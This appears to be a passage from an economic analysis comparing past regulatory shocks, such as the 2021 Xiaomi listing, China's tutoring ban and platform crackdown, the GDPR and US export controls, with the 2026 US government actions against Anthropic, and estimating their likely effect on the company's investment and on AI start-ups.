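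Share prices reflect investors' expectations of a company rather than its ability to raise money, and most start-ups have no share price. Researchers therefore also use difference-in-differences, a method that compares companies or industries affected by a government measure with similar ones that were not. If venture deals fall from 100 a month to 80 in a regulated industry and from 100 to 95 in a similar unregulated one, researchers using this method would attribute 15 of the 20 lost deals to the regulation.

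That conclusion holds only if both industries would otherwise have followed the same path. The method also exaggerates the damage if investors move their money from the first industry to the second, because the second industry's gain makes the first one's loss look larger.

### Xiaomi in 2021

The closest parallel to the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic is its dispute with Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker. On 14 January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the department put Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Under an executive order, Americans would have to stop buying Xiaomi's shares from 15 March and sell any they owned within a year of the listing.

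The Department of Defense gave no reasons until Xiaomi sued. It then produced a two-page memo, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia described in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The memo relied on two facts: Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, and its chief executive had received a state award for entrepreneurs. More than 500 other people had received the same award, including a maker of chili sauce.

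Xiaomi's co-founder Bin Lin, who was also a plaintiff, described the damage in sworn declarations. By 16 February the company's shares had fallen 9.5%, a loss of about $10 billion, while shares in similar companies had risen. Xiaomi had raised a third of its 2020 financing in American markets and would have to find roughly $1.5 billion a year elsewhere. The index publisher FTSE Russell decided to drop the shares from its global and Chinese indexes.

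The harm also went beyond what the order covered. A European customer withdrew from a planned partnership, two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands, and two senior recruits turned down jobs. All this happened before the ban on buying shares began, which supports Krishna Rao's argument in Anthropic's case that customers may go further than the law requires.

Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the restrictions on 12 March, three days before they were due to start. He found that the Department had too little evidence and had read the word "affiliated" in the statute far too broadly. The Treasury soon confirmed that Americans could keep trading the shares, according to the law firm Steptoe. In May the Department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

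Pandaily's *Xiaomi Shares Surge After US Court Suspends Investment Ban* reported that Xiaomi's shares rose 7.5%, from HK$22.75 to HK$24.45, on the first trading day after the injunction. It gave their fall since mid-January as 22.5%. If that fall was measured up to the ruling, the rebound recovered about a quarter of the loss.

Chinese technology shares dropped sharply from the middle of February, so the Department is not to blame for the whole 22.5% fall. The 9.5% fall in the first month is better evidence of the ban's effect, since similar companies were gaining at the time. The rebound shows that investors cared about the ban and quickly revised their view when a court suspended it.

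### Other companies on American lists

American blacklists differ greatly in their legal force. Rhodium Group's *De-Risking US Securities Investment in China* (2024) separates those with severe legal consequences, such as the Treasury's ban on investing in certain Chinese companies, from those that mainly send a signal. The Pentagon list that Hesai challenged belongs to the second kind.

A legal ban does seem to make investors sell. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tighter restrictions, says American fund managers have sold their holdings in most of the companies under the Treasury ban. It found three out of 70 still in the portfolios of BlackRock and Vanguard. The count comes from an advocacy group, but the result is unsurprising because these large funds must obey the ban.

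Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to send almost anything from the United States to a company on its Entity List, and the department usually refuses. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it, between 2012 and 2024. They estimate that being on the list reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, on average over five years. The estimated revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth.

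Listing had no significant effect on the companies' solvency. They shrank and spent their cash, but there was no sign that lenders had abandoned them. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies borrowed less because they had fewer assets to offer as security. The study included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it would have missed any that failed quickly. It had usable data for only about one in eight of the Chinese companies on the list.

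Sanctions can also have almost no visible effect on a company's business. *Targeting the Corps* examined the sanctions that the US imposed in July 2020 on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a Chinese state organisation. When they were imposed, connected companies' share returns were 1% to 2% lower than those of other companies. The connected companies' accounts showed more unsold goods but no loss of profitability, size or liquidity, and there was evidence that cheaper borrowing had protected them.

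Sanctions on Chinese technology companies also hurt their American suppliers. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms*, an event study of the suppliers' shares, finds a risk-adjusted fall of 2.2%. Suppliers with closer ties to a target stand to lose more.

### China's action against its internet companies

China's campaign began in November 2020, when the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. They opened an antitrust investigation of Alibaba the next month. In an event study by City University of Hong Kong, Alibaba's shares fell about 15% relative to the market index, and their abnormal return over seven days was −8.5%. Competitors' shares rose, so investors evidently expected them to gain from Alibaba's trouble.

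The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that in the weeks before, China's internet regulator had expressed concern about Didi's data and advised the company to delay the listing. Days after the listing, the regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Asia Business Daily's *Investment Warning for Chinese Platform Companies* reported that the shares had lost 43% by 27 July. That figure includes the movement of the overall market, so it is not an abnormal return.

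China then required companies to get state approval before listing abroad. A year after the Ant decision, Fortune found that some companies had chosen Hong Kong or the mainland instead, and others had put their plans on hold indefinitely. A listing is one of the main ways venture funds get their money back, and a fund has less reason to buy shares it can't sell later.

#### Private tutoring

The harshest measure came on 24 July 2021, when China banned tutoring companies from teaching school subjects at weekends and in the holidays, which was their main business. Companies that taught compulsory subjects could also no longer raise money from stock markets or foreign investors, according to The Standard's *Tutoring market shakeup puts parents punters in a bind*.

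Venture funds had put $10 billion into the sector in 2020 alone. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, later lost 90% of its market value and dismissed 60,000 employees, according to The Wire China's *Hard Knocks* (2022).

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, used job advertisements and company registrations to measure the wider damage from China's tutoring ban. VoxChina's *The Economic Toll of China’s Tutoring Ban* puts the loss at more than three million job openings in four months. Sports and arts tutoring companies also cut back, although the government was encouraging them, partly because many of their owners also ran academic tutoring businesses. New company registrations were still depressed in 2022.

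#### What happened to venture investment

China published draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms in November 2020. The final version took effect on the day of its release in February 2021, the trade publication AVCJ reported. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 41 industries in which the largest platforms were active with 127 others, from 2020 to 2022. In the 41 industries, the number of monthly investments fell by about 23% and the number of new companies by 17%, relative to the others.

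Most of the fall was in early-stage funding. Rong and colleagues found no sign that investors had mainly moved their money abroad. Founders who did start companies tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms, presumably to escape regulatory scrutiny.

The guidelines may not be the only cause. The Didi investigation, the tutoring ban and the new listing rules came in the same period and affected some of the same industries, so the comparison probably measures the effect of the whole campaign better than the effect of the guidelines alone.

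Total funding rose at first. Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021 while the campaign cut the value of listed Chinese shares by $1 trillion, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. The data firm Preqin (2021) counted more than $67 billion of venture deals in Greater China in the first half of that year. These figures are compatible with the study because investors could have avoided the targeted industries and spent more elsewhere.

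The weakness came later, when the number of new technology start-ups in China fell by more than 20% from 2022 to 2023, according to official figures reported by The Diplomat (2024). By then the economy was slowing and relations with the United States had worsened, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the campaign caused. Regulators declared Alibaba's three-year "rectification" complete in August 2024, but the venture capital market did not return to what it had been, and KrASIA reported that the state was taking a larger role in it.

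### Rules and uncertainty that affect whole sectors

#### European data-protection law

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, uses two commercial databases to compare venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, according to its publisher, INFORMS. After May 2018, European ventures completed fewer deals and raised less money than ventures elsewhere. The effect was strongest for new companies, companies that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers.

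The estimated fall in investment became smaller over time. The first version, from November 2018, covered only the first few months and found that the amount invested had fallen by more than 50% and the number of deals by 18%, as the think tank ITIF (2018) reported. When the journal published the final version, AdExchanger reported a 36% fall in investment. Both estimates are relative to other countries, so if American investment was booming for unrelated reasons, they could show a fall even if European ventures raised as much as before.

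A later working paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), reports that American investors became less likely to lead European funding rounds or to invest alone. The lead investor usually examines the company and negotiates the terms, so a start-up without one may lose expertise as well as money. Lead investors in completed rounds also tended to be closer to the company, which suggests that local investors took over some of this work.

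#### Policy uncertainty and elections

Investors may also hold back because they do not know what the rules will be. Spending on a factory or a data centre is hard to reverse, so a company that expects a government decision soon has a reason to wait for it.

*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) built an index from newspaper articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and government policy together. When the index rose, companies in industries that depended more on government contracts cut their investment more than others did. Across the US economy, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall in investment of about 6%.

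Bad economic news can both raise the index and reduce investment, so the 6% fall in investment is weak evidence that uncertainty was the cause. The comparison between companies is stronger evidence, because a recession affects all of them. The index can also diverge from investors' mood, as it did in 2017, when it was high while American share prices rose steadily.

Julio and Yook (2012) avoided part of this problem by studying elections, since many countries fix the dates years ahead. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* covers companies in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005. Investment was 4.8% lower in election years than in other years, seemingly because companies were waiting for the result. However, some governments can choose when to hold elections and may call them when the economy is strong, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of elections on investment.

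How a trade dispute affects investment also depends on the type of investor. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that independent Chinese venture funds invested less in industries more exposed to the trade war with the United States, partly because they were less likely to sell their stakes successfully. Government-funded venture funds did not invest less. Total investment can therefore stay steady even as private investors cut back.

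### When capital left

The table compares the main earlier cases with the American actions of 2026. "Court review" means a realistic chance of getting a judge to suspend the measure.

| Case | Warning | Court review | What it threatened | Who it hit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, 2021 | None before the listing; two months before the ban | Yes | Access to American investors | One company, among others on the list | Shares fell 9.5% in a month and partly recovered after the injunction |
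| Chinese tutoring ban, 2021 | Little | No | The whole business | A whole sector | One leading company lost 90% of its value |
| Chinese platform campaign, 2020–22 | Three months for the guidelines | Very limited | Growth, takeovers and foreign listings | Many related industries | Number of investments down about 23%, relative to other industries |
| GDPR, 2018 | Two years | Yes | Some uses of personal data | Nearly every sector | Fewer and smaller deals, especially for new companies |
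| Anthropic designations, 2026 | Days | Yes | Defence sales | One company | Record fundraising |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, 2026 | None | Yes | Suppliers, investors and customers | One company and its partners | Suspended after four weeks |
| June licence requirement, 2026 | None | Narrow | Two new models | One company | Lifted after 18 days |

Government action seems to affect investment most when it threatens the business itself. The tutoring companies lost the right to sell their main product, which left investors almost nothing to value. Under the GDPR, the companies that depended most on data suffered more than others. Founders in China moved away from business models that regulators disliked, which a single fine would have given them little reason to do.

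Share prices fall faster when government action comes as a surprise, but advance notice does not protect investment. European companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR, and one study found that venture funding still fell when enforcement began. The effects were much smaller after the law's adoption in 2016, so investors apparently responded less to the announcement than to the start of enforcement, when breaking the rules became expensive.

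Court review helped Xiaomi because the judge blocked the ban before it began and the government then dropped it. A three-year lawsuit would have helped its shareholders much less. China's tutoring companies had no comparable way to stop the new rules. But their case can't show how much the lack of court review mattered, because the rules were also sudden, covered a whole sector and destroyed the companies' main business.

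Measures against a whole sector leave investors with fewer alternatives within it. Investors could buy shares in Alibaba's competitors when China investigated Alibaba, but China's ban on for-profit tutoring applied to every company in that business. Other sources of money can reduce the harm, as cheap loans did for the companies connected to the Xinjiang organisation.

### What carries over to the American actions of 2026

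Based on these conditions, the designations should have had only a small effect on Anthropic's funding. They were sudden, but they threatened less than 1% of its revenue, left investors free to buy its shares and could be challenged in court. The company's record year fits the earlier cases, although its rapid growth would also have hidden a moderate effect.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was far more dangerous than the narrower designations. The Entity List study is the best guide to it, because that list also separates companies from their suppliers. Anthropic depends on American chips and data centres at least as much as most listed Chinese companies depended on American parts, and it could not have turned to Chinese suppliers instead. A lasting ban might have done at least as much damage as the 58% loss of revenue in that study. The narrower designations had no such effect, so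 the 58% figure does not apply to them.

The June licence requirement is harder to classify. It was sudden, offered little chance of court review and took the newest products off the market. If it had continued, it would have resembled the tutoring ban more than the Xiaomi case. But it lasted 18 days and left the older models on sale. Election studies suggest that investors may wait out a short period of uncertainty, but election dates are known in advance, whereas nobody knew in June when the requirement would end.

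Anthropic also had a stronger reason than most companies not to delay investment, because it faced competition for chips. Policy uncertainty should therefore reduce investment in frontier AI less than it does in ordinary companies on average.

Baker, Bloom and Davis measured companies' exposure by how much they depended on government contracts. This measure would have missed much of the risk to Anthropic, which was barely exposed by that standard, because the June requirement affected its private customers through export law.

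The findings on listed Chinese companies need a further adjustment before they are applied to Anthropic, because Chinese banks and state funds can support a company for political reasons. The closest equivalents to these backers for Anthropic are the suppliers that invest in it, such as Amazon and Google, but they also sell to the US government and might not support Anthropic against a direct order.

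The European and Chinese venture studies apply better to small AI developers than to Anthropic. A venture fund worried about regulation can choose from hundreds of other start-ups, but an investor who wants a large stake in frontier AI has only a few companies to choose from. In both studies, the youngest companies suffered most. So if the 2026 actions discouraged investment, the effect is more likely to appear in the number of new developers that found their first investors than in Anthropic's share price.

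A fall in that number would be difficult to measure in 2026 because investors were putting so much money into AI generally. Researchers could compare start-ups that train their own models with those that build products on other companies' models, since a licence requirement like the one in June threatens the first group more directly. But start-ups in the second group would also lose service if the government took their supplier's model offline, as happened to Legion LegalTech, so the comparison would understate the effect.
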